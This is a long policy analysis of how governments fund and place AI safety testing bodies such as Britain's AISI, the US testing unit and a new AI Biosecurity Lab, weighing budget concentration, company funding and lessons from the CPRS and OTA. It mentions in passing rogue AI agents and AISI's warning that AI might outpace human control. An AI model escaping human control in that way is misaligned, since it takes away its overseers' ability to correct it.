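The British and American budget announcements on AI don't define budget concentration. The term could mean that one body holds most of a government's money for AI risk, that one budget line funds an entire unit, however small, or that most of the money goes to one kind of risk, such as cyber attacks, however many bodies share it.

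A government can have one of these without the others. If it gave ten ministries £10 million each to defend against AI-assisted hacking, no ministry would hold more than a tenth of the money, but none of it would go towards biological weapons. AISI, by contrast, studies several kinds of risk, but its planned £240 million for the four years from April 2026 came through one ministry. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists that sum within £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting more benefit from AI. AISI's share was 12 per cent of the programme, whose aims are mostly economic.

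Congress also gave the American unit a single budget line. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, lawmakers guaranteed "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but set no minimum for the unit. Agencies need the appropriations committees' approval before they cut or redirect money for any programme listed in the lawmakers' report. This makes it harder for a host agency to take money from a unit's line, which British ministers can do without a separate vote. It's less clear what the rule protects when the line sets only a maximum.

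### Measuring it

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest body's share of the total. It does not depend on how the other bodies divide the rest. If the largest body has half the money, the measure is 50 per cent whether one other body has the remaining half or fifty bodies have 1 per cent each.

The sum of squared shares, with each share written as a fraction, takes all of them into account. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure competition in markets. The index is 1 when one body has all the money and 1/*n* when *n* bodies have equal shares. In the example above, it is 0.5 for two equal bodies and 0.255 for one large body and fifty small ones (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²).

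Britain's October 2026 package, for example, included £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, and £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure. These three sums total £355 million, so their shares are 46, 34 and 20 per cent, and the index is about 0.37 (0.465² + 0.338² + 0.197²). Three equal sums would give 0.33, so the money looks fairly evenly spread.

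That calculation assumes the sums cover the same years, but HM Treasury didn't give years for any of them. AISI would get £40 million a year if its money lasted three years, biosecurity £33 million if its money lasted five, and the NERV Centre £35 million if its money lasted two. AISI would then have the largest share instead of biosecurity.

Of the biosecurity money, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures. The Treasury doesn't say who will hold the £65 million, but the initiative also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The 46 per cent is therefore the share for biosecurity as a whole, whereas AISI's 34 per cent goes to a single body.

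The three sums also leave out £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. Adding it brings the total to £415 million, which matches the figure for AI security in *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first announced the Shield in May. The NERV Centre will be at the NCSC, so if the NCSC also holds the Shield's money, it will have the largest share, ahead of AISI.

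| How to group the money | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The three sums as announced | Biosecurity 46%, AISI 34%, NERV Centre 20% | 0.37 |
| By body, without the Shield | AISI 34%, lab 28%, NCSC 20%, other biosecurity 18% | 0.27 |
| By body, with the Shield at the NCSC | NCSC 31%, AISI 29%, lab 24%, other biosecurity 16% | 0.26 |
| By risk, with the Shield | Biosecurity 40%, cyber 31%, AISI (several risks) 29% | 0.34 |

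The rows by body treat the £65 million as if one body held it. If several agencies share it, the index is slightly lower.

Some of the announced sums may also overlap. Professional Security reports that the Budget included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The £154 million may include the £130 million for the Shield and the NERV Centre. If so, biosecurity is still the largest subject, with 34 per cent of £479 million. If the £154 million is separate, cyber defence is the largest, with 47 per cent of £609 million. Both totals assume that the £40 million is separate. Given this uncertainty, 0.37 is useful as a worked example but not as a measure of how concentrated British spending on AI risk is.

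Even with clear dates and no overlaps, the package would show only how ministers divided some new money. AISI already had £240 million in DSIT's plans, while the lab did not yet exist and had nothing. Adding that £240 million would raise AISI's share of the three sums from 34 to 61 per cent, if its new money covers the same four years. But the higher figure leaves out the existing budgets of the NCSC and the health agencies. If they spend a lot on AI-enabled threats, AISI's true share could be below 34 per cent.

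How concentrated the money looks also depends on what is counted in the total. UKRI, the national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, more than six times AISI's planned £240 million. Most of that probably doesn't belong in a total for frontier AI risk, but some of it might, such as research on explaining why an AI system gives a particular answer, which could help testers. Somebody would have to go through the projects to decide which ones to count.

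### The case for one large body

A unit needs a range of specialists to test a frontier model properly. Suppose this takes 20 people, including hackers, biologists and the engineers who run the tests. If the government divided a hundred of AISI's technical staff equally among ten ministries, each ministry would have ten people, which is too few.

Output figures don't clearly support the argument for scale. AISI has tested more than 30 models, while the American unit had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with perhaps 30 people. The smaller unit doesn't look less productive. But an evaluation could take a week or several months, and the counts don't measure how thorough the tests were. The better evidence for scale is that long, repeated tests are expensive, and a small team would have to cut them short.

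The need for computing power is a weaker reason to concentrate the money. AISI uses public supercomputers through the AI Research Resource, whose capacity the government plans to expand twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. The medicines regulator could in principle use the same machines without sharing AISI's budget, as long as someone decided whose tests go first.

A single employer also keeps public bodies from bidding against each other for staff. If AISI, the NCSC and the new lab all want the same five people who understand both pathogens and language models, each may raise its offer, and the taxpayer could pay more to hire them. This could happen soon, because the Cabinet Office expects the lab to attract leading technical talent from industry and universities, as AISI does (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). However, ministers could agree common pay limits to reduce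 the bidding without merging the budgets.

The remaining argument is that companies want one contact in government. In the UK government's *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given in April, Dan Jarvis said AISI was working directly with a range of companies on frontier AI. But the companies also deal with other British bodies. After OpenAI's technology uncovered the PHP flaws in October, NCSC experts worked with the company to contain the fallout, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The lab will also have its own access to models. There is no obvious sign that having several contacts has put the companies off. Press reports that they withheld new models from AISI in September blamed a request from the White House rather than confusion about which British body to contact.

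### The case against

Ministries and regulators may never develop their own expertise if one body has most of the money. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. Narayan used this history to argue for institutions with deep expertise, but it is arguably a better case for funding regulators than for funding AISI, because the inspectors' job was to enforce the law, which AISI can't do.

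The October package contains little that is clearly for sector regulators, such as those for finance, communications and medicines. It does not name any of them as the recipient of a main sum. The medicines regulator will work with the new lab on rules for medicines designed by AI, and the Cyber Shield money will pay for planning a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where organisations can test new security tools. techUK notes that the government's plan for AI assurance, meaning outside checks on AI systems, has no dedicated funding line.

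The October increase for AISI alone was 12 times the £10 million that the British government promised in February 2024 to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. If ten regulators shared that £10 million equally, each could employ six testers for a year at the £145,000 salary that AISI advertised in 2025, with some money left for pensions and equipment.

AISI's funding may not be the reason regulators lack AI experts. The financial and communications regulators charge fees to the companies they oversee, so they have income besides Treasury grants. If ministers had never funded AISI, they might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

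Some other public bodies have built expertise alongside AISI. Two government pilots with frontier models have helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC is working with AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. But the NCSC is part of a large intelligence agency and already had many technical staff. A small regulator would probably find it much harder to build similar expertise.

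A single budget also makes any one cut more dangerous. Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its money in a given year. If one body does all the work, the chance that everything stops is 10 per cent. If three bodies each have a third of the money and the cuts are independent, the chance that everything stops is only 0.1 per cent (0.1³), but the chance that at least one body loses its money is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). The expected loss is 10 per cent of the money either way. Splitting the money therefore makes a total loss much less likely, but the government will lose some of the work more often. The cuts are unlikely to be independent, though, since a chancellor who wants to save money on AI could easily cut all three bodies in the same Budget.

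The same index can measure how concentrated a unit's own income is. In 2026 the American unit got about two-thirds of its money from its appropriation and a third from its loan, which gives an index of 0.56, compared with 1 for a unit with a single source. But the loan is temporary, so the index overstates how much it protects the unit.

Restrictions on publishing seem to have been a bigger problem so far than budget cuts. AISI's planned budget fell by only 9 per cent in April 2026, and it kept working after the prime minister abolished its host. In America, officials reportedly stopped the unit's publications in a year when its appropriation was unchanged. A second testing body with its own money and the right to publish might have kept the public informed, although the White House might have stopped it too.

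A host that controls a unit's money can also shape its research without an explicit order, by paying for the tests it likes. The clearest example of a host changing priorities is the American unit's 2025 task list, which focused on "demonstrable risks", though Lutnick made that change openly. In Britain, HM Treasury justified the October security spending partly by saying it would encourage businesses to adopt AI. That aim might make it easier for AISI to get money for tests that reassure buyers than for research on whether development should slow down. There isn't much sign of this yet. About a month after the chancellor announced the extra £120 million, AISI's directors sent the prime minister their warning that AI might outpace human control.

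Spreading the money among ministries would reduce any one host's influence, but it could leave nothing for the risk of losing control of AI, which isn't clearly any ministry's responsibility. LBC reported that opposition critics called even the October package a "shopping list of projects" without a clear strategy. A central budget seems better for testing models, and particularly for risks that no ministry is responsible for. Regulators and ministries still need smaller budgets of their own to work out what the results mean for a bank or a hospital.

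### Company money in the Alignment Project

Some of the companies whose models AISI tests also help fund its Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also contributed, but the announcement doesn't give its share. Other supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Australia's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, and several philanthropic funders. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and AISI's scientists mentor the researchers.

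OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, or about 21 per cent. If the company stopped contributing, outside researchers would lose grants, but AISI could continue its tests. Replacing the money would take about 9 per cent of AISI's £60 million budget for one year. OpenAI probably has more influence over AISI by controlling access to its models than by contributing money.

Having multiple funders is a modest safeguard, because no single company seems to provide most of the money. The project also has an expert advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser. But one member works for Google DeepMind, and the announcement doesn't explain who makes the final decision on grants or whether members must stand aside when their employer has an interest. The project may have rules on this that the announcement leaves out.

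Company money could also influence which questions researchers ask. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company's support complements its internal alignment work. If the grants produce methods OpenAI can use to make its models safer, everyone benefits. But a researcher who wants to show that a popular safety method doesn't work may worry about not getting the next grant, even if OpenAI would never interfere. Public funders could reduce that worry by reserving some of their money for critical studies.

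### Company credits in the AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab relies far more on company contributions, with up to two-thirds of its £300 million coming from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

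The lab can use public money to hire a virologist or buy laboratory equipment, but it can't use the companies' model credits for either. The companies also set the prices of their own models, so a company that spends £30 million to provide a service it would sell for £100 million can announce a £100 million contribution. The Cabinet Office doesn't explain how it or the companies valued the credits.

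The index is misleading here because it does not account for interests that funders share. Three equal contributions of £100 million produce 0.33, the lowest possible value for three funders, but two of the three sell similar products and have a similar interest in what the lab says about them.

The lab could also become dependent on a supplier's technology. Suppose its staff spend two years building a system that searches hospital reports for signs of a new disease, and adjust it to suit one company's model. When the credits run out, the lab must either pay the full price or rebuild the system around another model and check again that it doesn't miss outbreaks. The risk is lower if staff regularly run the system on several companies' models. The lab has some alternatives, since Google DeepMind says it will look to provide access to its own models, and Basecamp Research, a London company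 that applies AI to biology, has also promised access.

The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, so it won't have to judge its suppliers' models as AISI does. But its scientists will use very capable models for biological research, and may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. They would then have to criticise a company that provides up to a third of the lab's resources.

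The Cabinet Office promises that the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It also wants philanthropists to contribute, which could reduce the companies' share. It hasn't yet given details of the committee, and the announcement contains no rules on conflicts of interest. The most useful rules would let the scientists publish without a supplier's consent and require them to report dangerous model behaviour to AISI. The companies would probably accept such rules more readily before the lab depends on their credits.

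## Whether the unit should sit at the centre of government

The argument for putting an analysis unit in the offices of the prime minister or president has four premises:

1. Frontier AI risks cross ministries.
2. A unit inside one ministry can't get the information it needs from the others, or get them to act on its findings.
3. The centre of government can do both.
4. This gain outweighs what the unit loses in independence, expertise and stability.

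If a unit in a ministry can already get most of what it needs, the gain from moving it to the centre is small, and even a modest loss could outweigh it. The answer also depends on the alternative. A government could leave the unit in a ministry, give it its own statute, or put it under the legislature.

### Whether the risks cross ministries

Frontier AI is widely agreed to affect many ministries at once, but that is not enough reason to put the unit at the centre of government. Obesity, illegal drugs and flooding also affect many ministries, and a prime minister's office with an analysis unit for each of them would soon be too big to serve the prime minister.

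Supporters of central placement can reply that frontier AI moves unusually fast and often has no obvious lead ministry. The British ministers' letter about Mythos Preview came only eight days after Anthropic announced the model, which left little time to argue over who was responsible. This reply is good but applies to only part of the unit's work. Britain already has a strong lead body for cyber attacks, the NCSC, but none for loss of control, which is therefore the best reason for a central unit.

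### What a unit in one ministry can get

AISI did rather well inside DSIT. The Indian Express reported that it recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It also got early access to Mythos Preview and worked with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory, which shows that a unit in one ministry can get help from others.

But those partners had something to gain. The Home Office, for example, wanted research on criminal misuse of AI, which AISI offered to do jointly. It would have been harder to persuade a department to admit that its systems had many weaknesses, or to spend its own money on a risk that mostly threatened others.

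Patrick Diamond, a former head of policy planning in 10 Downing Street, and Vijay Luthra, a former civil servant, argue that the centre has to run anything that affects the whole of government. Their example, in Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*, is the Department for Exiting the European Union, which they say struggled because a line department can never direct its peers. One department is weak evidence for such a broad rule, especially since Brexit split the cabinet and a central unit might have struggled too.

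DSIT had a similar weakness, at least at first. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government (IfG), a think tank on British government, says the department struggled to exert influence across government. But Dunlop thinks Burnham should have given DSIT the backing it needed instead of abolishing it. A prime minister can lend a ministry much of the centre's authority by telling colleagues that the technology secretary speaks for him.

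A weaker form of the premise is more plausible. A unit in one ministry can get help from willing colleagues but will struggle to get it from unwilling ones. How much that matters depends on how often the unit's findings are expensive or embarrassing for another ministry.

### What the centre can get

Moving to the Cabinet Office doesn't guarantee results either. Dunlop points out that the Government Digital Service (GDS), which began there in 2011, struggled to implement digital transformation. AI adoption seems unlikely to be much easier to direct from there.

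GDS had a harder job than an analysis unit, though, because it wanted ministries to change how they ran their services. AISI mostly wants ministries to provide facts about their systems and consider its results. The centre of government can probably get them to do both, but it's less likely to get them to make expensive repairs, because they still control most of the money and staff.

Ministries sometimes act quickly on technical findings. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He was promoting his own programme, and he didn't say how much of the improvement came from the service. The service may also have succeeded more because it told departments exactly what was broken than because of its rank in government.

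The centre's authority also depends on the prime minister's interest. When David Cameron took office in 2010, officials offered him the Strategy Unit that had served Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. According to the New Statesman, he had no issues for it to work on, and the government disbanded it after six months. Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026), written for universities worried about the end of DSIT, argued that ministers' influence and ability matter more than the department's name. A unit would probably do better under a technology secretary who takes an interest in its work than under a prime minister who doesn't.

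### What independence means

We can judge a unit's independence by asking who appoints its head, who sets its agenda and who clears its publications. A head who owes the job to one politician has a reason to avoid upsetting that person. Whoever sets the agenda can keep the testers from examining an awkward question, and whoever clears publications decides whether outsiders can check the findings.

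A ministry doesn't offer much independence in any of these ways. When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in 2025, his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would explore everything from social harms such as bias to the most extreme risks, according to McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Kyle insisted that AISI's work wouldn't change, which may be nearly true if it had done little on those subjects, but a minister had still publicly ruled out part of its agenda.

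So AISI had less independence to lose in July 2026 than critics of centralisation might suppose, but it did lose someone to appeal to. The unit's head can hope that the prime minister will overrule a technology secretary who suppresses a report, but nobody in government can overrule a prime minister who does so.

### The Central Policy Review Staff

Britain had a central analysis unit, the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS), in the Cabinet Office from 1971 to 1983. It advised ministers collectively on long-term questions and on problems that crossed departments. It had the kind of access to ministers that supporters of central placement want, but it's an imperfect guide to AISI because it had no laboratory.

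Prime Minister Edward Heath, who founded the Central Policy Review Staff, chose Lord Rothschild to head it and gave him a fairly free hand in setting it up (The National Archives, *Central Policy Review Staff*). Plowden (1997), a former member, recalled in *Teaching the government to think* that the unit drew out the hidden agendas behind departments' proposals and occasionally dared to "think the unthinkable". A central unit can also survive a change of party. When Labour replaced Heath's Conservatives in 1974, Harold Wilson kept both the unit and Rothschild, according to Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament's debates.

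The CPRS had a harder time under Margaret Thatcher. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government machinery* (2013), a list of papers from her private office, shows that she discussed the unit's 1982 work programme with its head and later disliked its proposals on trade unions and pensions. She also had a separate Policy Unit inside 10 Downing Street, which sent her a note on the CPRS's shortcomings that November. A week later she concluded, "For what they are doing, they have far too many staff." The CPRS was at the centre of government, but the Policy Unit was closer to the prime minister. AISI could have the same problem with the AI Taskforce.

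In 1982 the chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, commissioned a CPRS paper on how to limit public spending. According to The Independent, it proposed replacing free universal health care with compulsory private insurance and charging for education. Ministers attacked the paper at a special cabinet meeting, and parts of it leaked to the press. Hansard (1982) records that the government then refused to publish it. Lord Kaldor, an economist, asked what assumptions about national income had led to its reported forecast of a 45 per cent basic tax rate. The minister didn't tell him, so outsiders knew the alarming forecast but couldn't check it.

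Under both parties, CPRS advice was confidential unless ministers decided to publish a particular report. In June 1983 Thatcher refused to release its papers before the usual 30 years had passed (Hansard, 1983). Historians can work with that delay, but test results for a frontier model would be useless to a hospital after 30 years.

Thatcher closed the unit at the end of July 1983. She told MPs that departments now had their own policy units, the Cabinet Office's secretariat did more to prepare ministers' discussions, and she had advisers of her own (Hansard, 1983). Plowden's blunter explanation was that she saw no need for the unit's advice. Her private papers support his version, though both could be true. The unit was probably not short of money, because its last full year was also its most expensive. It cost £1.1 million that year, 40 per cent more than in its first year at constant prices.

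Closing it was easy, and Thatcher later told MPs that the abolition had cost nothing and saved the £1.1 million (Hansard, 1988). AISI would be harder to give up because it produces test results that a prime minister can't get from ordinary advisers. But a prime minister could keep the testers and still stop them from asking awkward questions.

The CPRS lasted longer than some recent ministries. It survived for 12 years, while DSIT lasted just over three. All three departments that Theresa May created in 2016 have since closed or changed, and a British prime minister doesn't need Parliament's prior approval to abolish a ministry, according to the Institute for Government. Technology policy moves between departments especially often, so a unit in a technology ministry might be no safer than one in the Cabinet Office.

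### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of technical advice, because most of the government's experts worked for the president. The OTA produced about 750 studies and papers before it closed in 1995.

The OTA was strongly independent of the president. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, appointed the director for up to six years. The board could dismiss the director early, but neither party had enough votes to do so alone. The OTA could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director consulted the board first. A chair could also make the request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, which gave the minority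 party a way to seek studies.

OTA reports normally went to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. CPRS advice, by contrast, was normally secret. The law did let OTA's board withhold some material, and secrecy laws still applied.

The OTA's statute also weakens the argument that a unit needs to be near the head of government to get information, because it required federal departments to supply the data and technical help the OTA asked for. A similar law could oblige a health ministry to tell an AI unit which software its hospitals run. That law wouldn't make the ministry replace the software, so a unit at the centre might still be better at getting ministries to act.

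The OTA's law banned the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so an AI unit couldn't copy that law unchanged. Critics complained that the OTA's studies took too long for Congress's timetable, and a unit that tests a new model every few weeks would have to work much faster. Developers might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a body that reports to hundreds of politicians, although a strict secrecy rule could help.

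In 1995 Congress stopped funding the OTA as part of a drive to shrink government. The office had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million that year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995). Senator Ernest Hollings proposed an amendment to save the office, but the Senate set it aside by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

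Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2020 the Congressional Research Service described the law as still in force, so the OTA had a legal right to exist but no money. The House voted for $6 million to revive it in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. Congress had meanwhile asked its audit office to assess new technologies, and the auditors completed 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019.

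A statutory body within the executive would have some of the same protection. A prime minister couldn't abolish it by announcement, and the law creating it could set a fixed term for the head and a presumption in favour of publishing. But the law would have to do much more than establish the body. Korea's institute, for example, has a statutory basis but still depends on a laboratory and a ministry for posts and money.

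| Placement | Who appoints the head | Who sets the agenda | Who clears publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre: CPRS | Heath chose the first head | Ministers, with close control by Thatcher in 1982 | Ministers, case by case |
| Ministry: AISI in DSIT | Presumably the ministry | AISI, within a focus that the technology secretary could change | Unclear; AISI published many of its results |
| Statutory body | Whoever the law names | The body, within its legal duties | The body, if the law says so |
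| Legislature: OTA | Board with equal numbers from both parties | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Open by default; the board could withhold some material |

If independence mattered most, the design of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would be the best of these. A unit at the centre of government has an advantage only when a finding needs the prime minister's authority. A government therefore has to decide whether it is more worried that ministers will ignore a good warning or that the public will never see an awkward one.

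### What reorganisation costs

A government setting up its first unit can put it at the centre without moving anyone, whereas Britain had to move an existing unit. Creating a department costs at least £15 million directly, and lost productivity can add as much as £34 million, according to the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*.

Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, explains how the second figure was calculated. The Institute for Government assumed that a fifth of the staff would be 20 per cent less productive for ten months, which comes to about 3.3 per cent of a year's work (0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12). At the business and energy department created in 2016, that lost work was worth £34 million. AISI's 100 technical staff would lose about 3.3 person-years, or about 17 if the move disrupted all of them.

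These are rough estimates. The think tank says Whitehall keeps little information on what such changes cost or achieve, and Dunton notes that they can take far longer than ten months. But £15 million is the cost of a whole new department or a mid-sized merger, so moving AISI alone should have been much cheaper.

Pay can be the largest cost of reorganising departments. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost an estimated £173 million, of which £140 million went on aligning the salaries of staff from its two predecessors. AISI pays its testers a special allowance, so a host that places them alongside lower-paid officials might face the same problem on a smaller scale.

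Losing staff would probably hurt AISI more than the money would. Civil Service World reported that turnover among staff at Grade 6, a fairly senior rank, nearly doubled after the foreign and international development ministries merged in 2020. That was a merger of two large ministries, and AISI may have kept its teams intact. But even a few experienced testers would take a long time to replace.

Dunlop also objects that, by breaking up DSIT, Britain lost a department that could consider AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's digital strategy. The team that builds AI tools for the civil service is part of GDS, so it too is now outside both of Narayan's departments.

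The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* found that many of the ministers who worked on AI and technology stayed in government, but described the split of responsibilities as unclear. The think tank had earlier argued that disruption alone isn't enough reason to reject a change. AISI was testing the latest models again by October, so the move doesn't seem to have stopped its main work.

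The cost of reorganising was a reason not to move AISI in July 2026, and now that Burnham has moved it, that cost is a reason not to move it back. Dunlop still calls the change a mistake, but she asks Burnham for clearer responsibilities rather than a new DSIT.

### A mixed design

A government could also split the job. The technical staff would stay in an agency, and a small team at the centre would carry their findings to ministers.

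Britain ended up with something similar when Thatcher closed the CPRS. Departments kept their own policy units, the CPRS's chief scientist stayed on as scientific adviser in the Cabinet Office, and some of its staff joined the Policy Unit. That unit grew into a group of experts who shadowed selected departmental policy areas, according to the History of Government blog's *Filling the hole in the centre* (2024). In 1988-89 the Policy Unit cost about £350,000, less than a third of what the CPRS had cost six years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation.

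Plowden suggested a version of this in 1997. He thought that a think tank too close to the prime minister would find it hard to think independently, and that a freestanding one might look like a threat to the prime minister's authority. His "bold option" was a stronger Policy Unit alongside a separate body free to ask awkward questions.

For frontier AI, the mixed design would let test results reach the prime minister without putting the laboratory under the prime minister's direct control. The testers could keep their own pay rules, equipment and right to publish. If the next prime minister closed the central team, the testing would continue. AISI could easily support a central team of six, but a 30-person unit like the American one might need extra money for it, because six people would equal a fifth of its staff.

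The drawback of a central unit is an extra handover, from the laboratory to the central team. In the earlier example of five handovers, 33 per cent of findings got through. A sixth handover with the same 80 per cent success rate would cut that to 26 per cent. The central team would have to raise two of the other handovers to 90 per cent to get back to 33 per cent. If its own link with the laboratory also worked 95 per cent of the time, the total would rise to 39 per cent. The design therefore depends on the central team talking to the testers constantly rather than just forwarding their reports.

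A central team that knows the prime minister wants good news about AI adoption also has a reason to drop a caveat or soften a warning when it passes on the testers' findings. The testers should therefore brief ministers themselves on the most serious findings, and publish without the team's approval unless the details are dangerous. Ministries should be able to phone the laboratory directly, so that one busy official at the centre can't block everything.

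The central team would also pass ministers' questions to the laboratory. If every question arrived in the prime minister's name, urgent requests could crowd out long tests that nobody had asked for. The laboratory would need to reserve some of its time and money for questions it chose itself.

Britain would have to move AISI again to adopt this design in full. It could get some of the benefit with less disruption by leaving AISI in the Cabinet Office and giving its head a fixed term and a written right to publish. The United States' testers already work in a technical agency, so they wouldn't have to move, but the government would need to put their relationship with the White House in writing, including who can stop a report.
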